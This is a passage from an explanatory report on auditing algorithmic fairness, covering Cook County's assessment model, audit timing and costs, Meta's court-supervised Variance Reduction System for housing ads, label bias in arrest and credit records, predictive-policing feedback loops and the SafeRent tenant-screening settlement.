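| South, 2023 | −0.39 | +0.01, not significant | 26.7% | 26.7% |

In Chicago the reassessment removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes. Relative to the $543,000 home, the assessed value of a $200,000 home fell by about $39,000, which would save its owner about $660 a year if the whole change came from lowering the cheaper home's value. The improvement lasted through the two years that Liu followed and remained after owners' appeals. The new assessor's earlier reassessments, which didn't use the new model, had moved the slope by 0.05 at most, so a change of administration doesn't explain the improvement. But with only three areas, statistical tests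 can't firmly rule out chance. Liu's preferred test gives a p-value of 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the exact analysis.

The effect by race is less certain and easy to misread. Among homes with the same price, those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower assessments before the reform, probably because the old method pulled each home's assessment towards the neighbourhood average. The new model weakened that link, which made assessments more even but raised the relative tax on those homes.

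The northern suburbs had less to correct because their assessments were already much more accurate. The southern suburbs are harder to explain, since their assessments were as unequal as Chicago's in 2017. Liu's explanation is that changes in house prices had removed part of the inequality before the model was introduced. From 2017 to 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Suppose the county valued a $100,000 home at $130,000 and a $500,000 home at $400,000. If the first home doubles in price and the second gains a quarter while the county's valuations stay the same, those valuations become 65 and 64 percent of the new prices, and the inequality nearly disappears without any action by the assessor.

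The real change in the South's slope was smaller, from −0.46 to −0.38 under the frozen 2017 values, because rising prices evened out differences between neighbourhoods but not within them. Some of the slope within neighbourhoods isn't unfairness, because a home that happens to sell cheaply looks over-assessed even when the assessor valued it correctly.

The boom then ended, and in 2023 prices in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods rose by only 4 percent, less than in the most expensive ones. The model had valued each neighbourhood at about the level its prices had reached, and those values turned out too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, prices in the cheap neighbourhoods kept rising after the reassessment, so the same model undervalued those neighbourhoods, which made the result look fairer.

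Liu can't fully explain why the model was no more accurate than the old values in the South. She rebuilt two models from the county's archived data, and the flexible one did slightly worse than a simple regression in 2023, after matching or beating it in the four years before. That fits her account, but these were not the county's own models. She also found that when the northern suburbs were reassessed again in 2025, the same system did flatten the slope, by about 0.1. An auditor who looked only at 2022 would have concluded that it made no difference there.

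### When to test again

Liu argues that audits should be timed to changes in the market rather than to fixed dates. In the southern suburbs, the slope changed by nearly a fifth while assessed values stayed the same. New York's hiring law requires an audit every year, and the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, but neither requires one when the market changes. The AI Act also requires providers to collect performance data over a system's lifetime, but it doesn't specify which findings should lead to a review. Liu proposes comparing assessed values with recent sale prices in each part of the market, and ordering a full audit when the results for different parts diverge.

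She acknowledges that she hasn't shown this would work better than a yearly audit. In her own main example, drift in the South made assessments fairer, so an alarm there would have meant paying for an audit that only confirmed the improvement. By contrast, Liu cites research on Detroit, where home values fell faster than assessments and the tax became much harder on owners of cheap homes. A useful alarm should therefore track the direction of the gap as well as its size.

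An annual audit is easy to budget for, and outsiders notice when one is late, as with the reviews of the prison risk score PATTERN. But a gap that opens the week after an audit goes unchecked for almost a year, and if nothing has changed since the last audit, the organisation pays for one that finds nothing new. An audit that makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level also has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm, even if there are no real gaps.

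Testing after each change to the system requires no work while the system stays the same, and it catches the mistakes that updates introduce. Testing the finished Dutch software as well as the published formula could have revealed the swapped formulas in 2018. This schedule also produces few false alarms if the system rarely changes. But it would have missed all of the drift in the southern suburbs, and it gives vendors a reason to describe every update as minor.

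A data-triggered schedule needs a cheap, frequent check and a limit that triggers the full audit. Suppose an employer compares two groups' selection rates every month and orders an audit whenever the z-score reaches 1.96. Even if the tool treats both groups alike, there is a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the limit to 3 cuts that chance to about 3 percent, but it also raises the gap needed to trigger an audit. With 500 applicants a month from each group and half of them selected, that gap rises from 6.2 to 9.5 percentage points. Combining several months of results helps catch smaller gaps that persist.

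The limit also has a large effect on cost. Suppose a full audit costs $40,000 and a monthly check costs $500. In a year with no drift and no changes to the system, the annual schedule would cost $40,000 and the change-triggered one would cost nothing. Monthly checks would cost about $30,000 on average with a limit of 1.96, including $24,000 for needless audits, and about $7,300 with a limit of 3.

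Such checks are unusually easy in Cook County because homes sell every week and the prices are public. An employer can see its selection rates just as quickly. Reoffending records arrive too late for a monthly check, so a prison service can only watch early signs, such as the share of each group that the score flags or the number of arrests in each district. Those signs can mislead, as arrests for minor offences showed. For most tools it seems sensible to combine the schedules, with a full test after every substantial change, a monthly check with a strict limit, and a deadline for the next audit in case the monthly check misses something.

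## What a periodic fairness report contains

Repeated testing helps outsiders only if they can check the published results and compare them with the previous report. A report therefore needs to name the decision and the model version, describe the people covered, and give counts as well as rates. It should also state how much data is missing, how uncertain the results are, what the pass mark was, which results missed it and what the organisation did about them.

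### Checking a landlord's report

Suppose a landlord reports that its tenant-screening software had an impact ratio of 0.85 for Black applicants this year, up from 0.78 last year. The software now meets the four-fifths rule, but the increase alone doesn't show that it has become fairer. The landlord may have switched to a new version or lowered the cut-off score, which tends to push the ratio towards 1. It may also have sold the building with the widest gap, in which case the two figures describe different applicants.

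Readers need the counts as well as the percentages to work out whether the improvement could be due to chance. Suppose the software approved 300 of 600 white applicants in both years, while it approved 78 of 200 Black applicants in the first year and 102 of 240 in the second. The Black approval rate rose from 39 to 42.5 percent, but the z-score for that rise is only 0.7, so it is weak evidence of any real change.

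Missing data could erase the improvement. Suppose another 160 people applied this year without stating their race, and the software approved 65 of them. If 60 of the 160 were Black, with 15 approved, and the other 100 were white, with 50 approved, the software would have approved 117 of 300 Black applicants and 350 of 700 white applicants overall. The ratio would be 0.78 again. New York's hiring law requires the published summary to include the number of people the auditor left out, but a reader can't calculate the best and worst cases without also knowing how many of them the software selected.

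A landlord that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can always pass, so the report should say when the landlord set the mark. If a building fails, the next report should say whether the remedy there worked. If the landlord changes its method, it should recalculate the old figures to match, so that readers don't mistake a change in method for a change in treatment.

### A proposal based on sustainability reports

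*A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* proposes requiring companies to list every machine-learning model they use, state their fairness measures and the trade-offs involved, describe how they reduce bias, and release their datasets to the public or an outside auditor. The proposal is modeled on sustainability reports, which describe a company's environmental and social effects, often under the standards of the Global Reporting Initiative. Companies have to explain in those reports how they chose their topics, and the proposal would similarly require them to explain how they chose their fairness measures.

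Investors are among the intended readers, because a discrimination scandal can lower a company's share price. Microsoft had already warned shareholders in its 2021 annual report that flawed algorithms or biased data could damage its brand. According to the proposal, such warnings are too general for anyone to judge the size of the risk.

Critics often object that companies use sustainability reports as public relations, and companies could easily use fairness reports the same way. A company that picks its own measure can pick one it passes. Northpointe, for example, could have published accurate predictive values for its COMPAS risk score every year without mentioning false positive rates. The duty to disclose trade-offs would make this harder, but a company might satisfy it with a paragraph of generalities, or explain why it isn't complying and publish no figures. Investors might not mind,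 since discrimination that never leads to a lawsuit or a scandal costs them little.

Releasing the data is the best answer to this objection, because outsiders could then calculate whatever the company left out. It is also the hardest part to carry out, because many companies would have no race data to release. Data protection law in Europe and Britain generally forbids companies to process data on race, with exceptions such as consent. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* cites the argument that job applicants can't consent freely if refusing might expose them to more discrimination.

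A court settlement can decide which fairness measure a company must use, and the settlement over Meta's housing advertisements also set the pass marks and the reporting dates.

### The Variance Reduction System

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that Facebook's algorithms relied partly on protected traits when choosing who would see housing ads, according to the department's case page. It was the first federal lawsuit to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta settled the same month. It paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, stopped using one of its audience-selection tools for housing ads, and agreed to build a system it calls the Variance Reduction System.

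An advertiser on Facebook chooses a broad audience, but an automatic auction determines which members of that audience see the ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing ads:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1, and the software predicts a 2 percent chance that a user will click. The ad's total value is 0.30, so a shoe ad with a value of 0.34 wins. If the software predicts fewer clicks from Black users, they will see fewer apartment ads, even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

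The new system measures an ad's audience while the ad runs and adjusts the bid for later users. Raising the bid by 30 percent would give the apartment ad a value of 0.36, enough to beat the shoe ad. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains that the system receives only combined figures for each group, not any individual's sex or estimated race. It has to learn from other information about a user which adjustments will bring the audience closer to the target.

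### Variance and coverage

The target is the eligible audience, which consists of users who fit the advertiser's choices and have seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Variance is the gap between this audience and the people shown the ad. Meta calculates it from ad views, known in the industry as impressions:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose white users account for 50 percent of the eligible audience's ad views, Black users for 20 percent, Hispanic users for 20 percent and everyone else for 10 percent. If these groups account for 60, 12, 18 and 10 percent of one apartment ad's views, the differences are 10, 8, 2 and 0 percentage points. The variance is half their sum, or 10 percent, which means that one in ten of the ad's views would have to go to a different group for the shares to match.

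Coverage is the share of housing ads whose variance is within a given limit. In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), the two sides agreed on limits of 5 and 10 percent and set coverage targets that rose in three steps during 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. The table compares its first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), with its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which is the latest the Justice Department lists. The figures are for ads with more than 1,000 views, which the letter describes as the vast majority.

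| Ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% limit | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% limit | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% limit | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% limit | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including the separate targets for all ads with at least 300 views. For those ads, coverage at the 5 percent limit for race rose from 52.1 to 64.0 percent.

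These targets still allow large gaps. In the 2024 period, about one ad in seven exceeded the 10 percent limit for race, and an ad within the limit can almost exclude a small group. Suppose Black users account for 10 percent of the eligible audience's views but only 1 percent of a particular ad's views, and white users' share is 9 points higher for that ad. The variance is 9 percent, so the ad meets the limit even though Black users' share of its views is a tenth of their eligible share. Variance also ignores direction, so you can't tell from coverage whether the ads over the limit mostly missed Black users or white users. A report could fix both problems by adding each group's share of actual views divided by its share of eligible views, much like an impact ratio.

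### What Guidehouse recalculated

For each housing ad, Meta gave Guidehouse a table of views by group. Guidehouse calculated variance and coverage from these tables, and its results matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point in every row. It couldn't get records of individual users, so it also made up a set of users and ads, ran them through its own version of the calculation, and compared the results with Meta's. This goes further than the review that Imana and colleagues describe, in which Guidehouse "simply computes" the figures from Meta's data. But Guidehouse couldn't tell from either check whether Meta's tables correctly recorded who saw the real ads.

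The invented data showed how much the results depend on the random noise Meta adds to the group totals, which prevents anyone from working out an individual's race from them. Without noise, 54.2 percent of the invented ads were within the 5 percent limit, but with noise the average was 32.9 percent. Over 30 runs using the same ad views, one ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent.

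The noise usually makes an ad look less balanced than it is, which works against Meta. By 2024, Guidehouse had identified two situations in which the noise could help Meta. First, if more ads are just above a limit than just below it, the noise will move more ads from failing to passing than from passing to failing. Second, when noise would make a small group's count negative, Meta records zero, which can lower the variance of ads with few views. Guidehouse found that the first situation didn't apply to the real ads and accepted the second as standard practice.

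Meta also measures the eligible audience from daily samples, normally of 6,000 users. Guidehouse treated 385 as an adequate minimum because a sample of that size estimates a percentage to within 5 points, 19 times out of 20. That seems too lax when one of the variance limits is itself 5 percent. With 4,500 users, the smallest sample Meta normally expects, the margin is about 1.5 points. Some samples contained 385 users or fewer, and Meta left some views out of its calculations because a user's sex or location was unknown. Guidehouse calculated the most that these problems together could have changed coverage, and found that Meta would still have met its targets. Reporting missing data this way is useful because it shows whether the gaps could have changed the verdict.

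### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Meta's users state their sex but not their race. To measure variance by race, Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where each group lives. It applies Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race

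Here P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(place | race) is the share of the group's members who live in that ZIP code. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, a surname says nothing more about where someone lives. With invented figures for one surname and one ZIP code, the calculation looks like this:

| | Share of people with the surname | Members of the group in the ZIP code, per 100,000 | Product | Estimated probability |
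|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Black | 40% | 6 | 2.4 | 65% |
| Other | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | 8% |

Judging by surname alone, the person is probably white, but adding the address makes it more likely that they are Black. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability exceeds 50 percent, so it would count everyone with this surname in this ZIP code as Black, although about 35 in 100 of them would not be Black. If the ZIP code's white and Black figures were swapped, a person with this surname would have a 73 percent probability of being white, and the method would count every Black resident with the surname as white. People who live where their group is a small minority are therefore especially likely to be misclassified.

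A higher cut-off would reduce mistakes but leave more people without an estimate. Guidehouse found that variance and coverage were sensitive to the cut-off, but judged 50 percent reasonable because researchers, companies and regulators commonly use it.

Mistakes of this kind tend to hide gaps. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half white, and Black users account for 38 percent of an ad's views, a variance of 12 percent. If the method misclassifies 15 percent of each group, it will record 85 percent of the Black users' views and 15 percent of the white users' views as Black. The measured Black share of views is then 32.3 plus 9.3, or 41.6 percent. The eligible audience still appears evenly split, so the measured variance is 8.4 percent, which is within the 10 percent limit. An auditor who repeats the calculation with the same estimates will also get 8.4. To find the error, the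 auditor would need a sample of users who had stated their race.

### An outside audit

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by buying ads. They ran each ad twice for 24 hours with a budget of $20, and labelled one copy as a housing ad. They inferred from public statements that this label would switch the system on. The ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service rather than housing, because Meta can reject a housing ad that lacks the label. The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race, and arranged them so that a viewer's location revealed their race.

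Eighteen of the 36 pairs measured variance by race. In all 18, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it, and in 15 the system brought it below 5 percent. For sex, the variance was below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system, so Meta's adjustments may contribute little to a high coverage figure for sex.

The test of variance was partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads run with the system on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. Still, ads for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women would normally reach quite different people, so their similar audiences are good evidence that the system works as Meta describes.

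The audit also measured each ad's reach, the number of different people who saw it. The system reduced reach by an average of 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 percent. Reach matters because a company can meet a variance target by levelling down, closing a gap by making the better-treated group worse off without helping the other. If an ad reaches 600 white and 400 Black users from a balanced audience, and the system cuts both figures to 380, the variance falls to zero but neither group benefits. In four of six pairs for the hair product, the copy with the system reached fewer people in both groups compared.

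The two copies went to different people to avoid bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers could explain some of the differences. The system also took a few hours to start working, and it might perform differently in a campaign lasting weeks. But balance doesn't seem to require losing reach. When the researchers split the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

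The settlement counts views instead of people, which leaves another loophole. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal views by sex. The eligible shares have the same weakness because they are also based on views. If an audience contains equal numbers of men and women, but each man sees 300 ads a month and each woman 200, men's eligible share is 60 percent. An ad that gives men 60 percent of its views then has zero variance.

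Coverage also gives every ad equal weight, whether it has a thousand views or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes data on their size. The target for race lets 19 percent of ads exceed the 10 percent limit, and the largest 19 percent of the political ads accounted for 79 percent of those ads' views. The researchers have no evidence that Meta exempts large housing ads. They recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns. A simpler remedy would be to publish the share of views, as well as the share of ads, within each limit.

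Ebadolahi (2025) makes many of the same criticisms in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a paper for the advocacy group Upturn. The paper draws on the audit, so it isn't separate evidence for the audit's findings, but she adds that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations of traits such as race and sex. She also argues that targets shouldn't depend on how Meta distributed ads in the past, and that Meta releases too little data for a full independent audit.

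Meta's vice president of civil rights described a narrower aim in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). He said that the system makes an ad's actual audience more closely reflect its eligible audience, but did not promise that more people would see housing ads. By that standard Meta did what it agreed to do, and most of the critics' objections are to the agreement itself. The company also acknowledged in 2023 that the system has little chance to correct itself when an ad gets few views, and that the choice of baseline needed further discussion.

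Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit ads in the United States, which Austin announced in October 2023, looks weaker. No settlement set a target for these ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, Black users received 43 to 44 percent of the views. With a job or credit label, they received 55 to 60 percent, not much below the 60 to 65 percent without a label. This was one ad shown to three audiences, but the variance exceeded 10 percent each time.

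### The end of court oversight

The settlement ran until June 27, 2026. Five more reporting periods ended between the one the fifth report covered and that date, so half of the results the settlement called for may never have been published. The Justice Department last updated its case page and its separate page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, in January 2025. The sixth report wasn't due by then, so those pages can't show whether Guidehouse kept checking. The court docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduced in November 2025 had no entry after January 2023. In December 2023 Austin promised to post future reports on Meta's own page, and that promise is still the page's latest update.

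It is also unclear whether Meta kept the system running after the term ended. Its help page on the special label for housing, job and financial ads changed only in minor interface text between June 28 and August 1, 2026, according to the web archive ConductAtlas (2026). The label therefore seems to have survived, but the changes don't show whether it still triggers bid adjustments. An outsider could find out by repeating the paired ads, which cost Imana and colleagues $40 a pair.

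## How a passing test can hide or deepen inherited inequality

An auditor can check every figure in a fairness report and still miss an error in what the records measure. Police and credit records may describe accurately what officials and lenders did, and still be a poor guide to what everyone else did. The argument against trusting a passed test has four steps:

1. A tool predicts an outcome that somebody recorded, such as an arrest, in place of the outcome that matters, such as a crime.
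2. The records partly reflect how police, managers and lenders treated different groups in the past.
3. A test that compares the tool's predictions with those records repeats any distortion in them.
4. A pass therefore doesn't show that the tool is fair.

The third step is nearly a matter of logic, but the second is a factual claim, and how true it is depends on the outcome. The relevant distortion is label bias, in which the recorded outcome differs from the real one by different amounts for different groups. The argument applies to calibration and error rates, but not to selection rates or paired tests, which need no record of what people did later.

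### Arrests, past hires and credit history

Drug offences are the clearest case. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites evidence that US police are substantially more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people who commit drug crimes than white people who commit the same crimes. Many risk tools nevertheless count a drug arrest as reoffending.

Arrests for violence may be more reliable. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cited limited evidence that unequal policing isn't a major factor in these arrests. However, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reported that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. A tool that predicts only violent rearrest probably avoids the worst of the problem, but not all of it.

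The general scale of PATTERN, the federal prison risk score, already overpredicts rearrest for Black men. If police also arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, the scale overpredicts their actual reoffending by even more. The remedy under study is to predict reconviction instead, but that may not solve the problem. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) expect racial disparities in the step from arrest to conviction too.

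Nobody has a complete list of crimes, so researchers can only estimate the distortion. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compares otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data. It finds a gap in recorded reoffending of 12 to 19 percent, depending on the method, and treats that gap as racial bias. But people with similar court files may still differ in ways that affect whether they offend, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in offending.

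In hiring, the recorded outcome is often an earlier manager's choice, as when pymetrics trains its models on a client's current employees. If managers seldom hired women for a job, few of those employees will be women, and a model may score better on a test of how well it recognises current employees by repeating that pattern. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) gives the hiring tools of Amazon and others as examples, and adds that a tool's choices become training data for its next version. The error in hiring records is harder to estimate than the error in arrest records, because researchers can compare arrests with crime surveys, but most of what an employer knows about its workers' ability comes from the same managers.

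Credit history is another kind of stand-in. Tenant scores use people's record of repaying loans to predict whether they will pay rent. Shennan Kavanagh of the National Consumer Law Center (2024), which represented the plaintiffs against SafeRent, said there was "no evidence such data is predictive of tenants paying rent". That seems too strong, because someone who can't pay a credit card bill may well struggle with the rent. But the connection must be weaker for tenants with housing vouchers, which cover on average more than 73 percent of the rent, according to Cohen Milstein.

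Any mistake in using credit history to predict rent payment also affects racial and ethnic groups unequally. Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), a ruling in the SafeRent case, repeats the complaint's figures for median credit scores in October 2021: 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers.

### A calibrated score that is wrong about crime

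Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, half have a 60 percent chance of reoffending and half have a 30 percent chance. The police arrest two thirds of the reoffenders in one group and one third in the other. A tool then learns to predict rearrest accurately, using details such as past arrests and neighbourhood that reveal how closely the police watch a person.

| | People | Reoffend | Rearrested | Score |
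|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, higher risk | 500 | 300 (60%) | 200 | 40% |
| Heavily policed, lower risk | 500 | 150 (30%) | 100 | 20% |
| Lightly policed, higher risk | 500 | 300 (60%) | 100 | 20% |
| Lightly policed, lower risk | 500 | 150 (30%) | 50 | 10% |

The two groups share only one score, 20 percent. In each group, 100 of the 500 people with that score were arrested again, so the tool passes a calibration test. But 30 percent of the heavily policed people with that score reoffended, compared with 60 percent of the lightly policed people. If a judge detains everyone with a score above 30 percent, 500 heavily policed people go to jail, while the 500 lightly policed people who are just as likely to reoffend go home.

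An auditor can't discover this from the arrest records. The arrest numbers would be the same if the police caught two thirds of reoffenders in both groups and the second group reoffended half as often, and then the score would be right about crime too. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimates of the same misleading rates more precise. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) warns of this in its title.

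COMPAS passed Fogliato and colleagues' test of calibration by race, with a p-value of 0.49, but they found that a small amount of undetected crime could overturn the result. They supposed that some white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended without being caught, and searched for the smallest number that would make COMPAS fail. Twenty were enough if all had a score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers allowed no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score to be undetected, it took 30. These are worst cases, and real undetected reoffenders would probably be more spread out, but the arrest data can't rule out either case.

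The same method casts doubt on a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates merely result from unequal base rates. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that enough white reoffenders had escaped arrest (12 in every 100 white defendants) to make the true base rates equal. The racial gaps in error rates were then larger than the recorded gaps for most ways of distributing these undetected reoffenders across the scores. For instance, those with low scores add to the number of white reoffenders whom COMPAS failed to flag.

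Label bias can also make a sound score fail a fairness test. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated rearrest for white people. But the score would have been calibrated for actual crime if 1,001 of the 31,607 white people, about 7 percent of all white reoffenders, had reoffended undetected. In that case, lowering white people's scores to pass the test would have introduced a bias.

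Zilka and colleagues estimated the effect on four working risk tools, using court records from Harris County, Texas. They first matched Black and white people of the same sex and similar age and arrest history. The Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range, which seems modest. Then they estimated the crimes missing from the records:

crimes = arrests ÷ arrest rate

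If a group has 20 arrests for drug use and one offence in ten leads to an arrest, its members committed about 200 offences, of which 180 are unrecorded. The researchers took arrest rates from national surveys of drug users and crime victims. They assigned the unrecorded offences at random, with more going to people already arrested for the same kind of offence, then matched everyone again on arrests and estimated crimes combined. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 percent of the score range. On one tool with scores from 1 to 6, it rose from 0.06 to 0.36 points.

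The direction of this result isn't surprising, because the tools count arrests, so a group with more arrests per crime will get higher scores for the same crimes. The study adds an estimate of the size, which depends on national arrest rates that may not hold in Harris County. The results for Black and white people changed little when the researchers varied their other assumptions. The gap didn't grow for Hispanic people in the main analysis, but the victim survey had too few Hispanic cases for reliable arrest rates.

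### Predictions that create their own evidence

The distortion can grow if a tool's predictions affect which events people record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a simple model of software that directs police patrols. In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B.

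Each day the officer draws a ball from the urn, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. No ball is added for the other district, even if crimes happened there that day.

Suppose the districts have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because the police used to patrol A more. If the officer finds a crime on one visit in ten, 1,000 days will produce about 600 visits to A, which add 60 red balls, and 400 visits to B, which add 40 black ones. The urn is still about 60 percent red. The police now have twice as much data, and all of it seems to confirm that A has more crime. In any single run, the share of red balls will vary and then settle at a level that depends on luck and the starting balls, so the officer never learns that the districts have equal crime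 rates.

The model also exaggerates small differences in crime. If a visit finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent in B, a proportional allocation would send the officer to B on 52 percent of days. In the model, the officer ends up going only to B, because each extra ball for B makes another visit there more likely.

Ensign and colleagues then used figures from Oakland, California. The district with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen district had 7. Estimates based on health surveys suggested that actual drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first district. That difference would justify sending it 61 percent of patrols, but the model sent it all of them.

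Crimes that residents report enter the records no matter where the officer goes, which weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives the first district about 66 percent of patrols instead of 61 percent.

A routine accuracy check would miss the problem, because the software predicts crime in the district where police are sent, and that is where they find it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes officers discover, with a larger share discarded from the places they visit most. If the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B and finds a crime on one day in ten, the records will show nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90 percent of A's crimes and 10 percent of B's leaves an average of 0.9 in each, which correctly shows that the districts have equal crime rates.

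In simulations with the commercial program PredPol, this filter brought the predictions close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. But Ensign and colleagues assume in their model that officers and residents detect crime at its true rate everywhere. They acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption and say their remedy might not work if it is false.

### People with no recorded outcome

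A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have returned to court. An employer doesn't learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a landlord doesn't learn whether a rejected tenant would have paid the rent. Outcomes exist only for people whom someone earlier decided to release, hire or house, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

Suppose a landlord uses a tenant score to screen 1,000 applicants with housing vouchers and 1,000 without. The last column shows what would have happened if the landlord had accepted everyone.

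| | Accepted | Defaulted | Rejected | Would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vouchers | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Without vouchers | 700 | 35 (5%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |

The landlord can see only the accepted tenants, who default at the same rate with or without vouchers, so the score appears to work equally well for everyone. It is useful for applicants without vouchers, because those it rejects are six times as likely to default as those it accepts. For voucher holders it is useless, yet it rejects 80 percent of them. If most landlords in a city use the same score, the resulting systemic rejection also prevents those landlords from collecting the evidence that would expose the mistake.

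### SafeRent and the voucher holders

Mary Louis had a voucher that covered about 69 percent of her rent. According to her complaint, as Judge Kelley summarised it, a management company rejected her because her SafeRent Score was too low. When Louis offered references from landlords and employers, the company replied that it didn't accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She then moved to a more expensive apartment in an area with a high crime rate. Higher rent leaves less money to pay off old debts, so a rejection based on credit history could make the next rejection more likely.

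Monica Douglas, whose voucher covered about 57 percent of her rent, received the same kind of rejection from a different company. She appealed with the help of a housing advocacy group and got the apartment. If both accounts are accurate, a landlord could overrule the score.

SafeRent argued that it made no housing decisions and that the complaint had no figures on who got housing. The second objection had some force, because the plaintiffs had shown that credit scores differ by race and that SafeRent used credit history, but not how SafeRent Scores differed by race. Judge Kelley dismissed the consumer protection claims and let the discrimination claims continue, at a stage when a court must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. That same month, a court in Connecticut held a full trial over another of the company's screening products and found insufficient evidence that the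 company had made housing unavailable.

SafeRent denied wrongdoing in the Massachusetts case but agreed, in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), to pay up to $2.275 million, including as much as $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. For five years, it must also leave the score and any accept-or-decline recommendation out of reports for landlords who use its "affordable" model. The same applies to its other models unless the landlord certifies that the applicant isn't using a voucher. Landlords still get the underlying information. Under the *Final Approval Order* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts will supervise the case for the same five years.

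SafeRent may score voucher holders again only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, or another body acceptable to both sides finds the new score valid for them. This is a better safeguard than a general promise of fairness because it specifies an outside tester and whom the score has to work for. But the agreement doesn't define "valid". A tester could take it to mean that the score predicts default among voucher holders whom landlords accepted, and the imaginary score above would pass that test. Liu also classifies the requirement as a one-time validation, so a score that passed could later become less accurate without anyone having to retest it.

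A larger gap is that SafeRent can still send landlords an ordinary credit score from another company, as long as it names the source. A landlord who relies on that score could reject the same voucher holders for the same reason.

### Human decisions carry the same history

Removing the software doesn't remove the history of unequal treatment, because police officers, managers and judges made the records it uses, and the people who would decide without it may share their habits. Dobbie and Yang report racial differences in bail and detention that defendants' risk of misconduct can't explain. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe judges who jail low-risk people, release high-risk people and treat similar cases differently from one day to the next.

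The best-known evidence in favour of algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions by training a model to predict what defendants would do if released. To deal with selective labels, they relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges releasing far more people than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes are known, then let the model choose which of them to jail and compared its choices with those of stricter judges.

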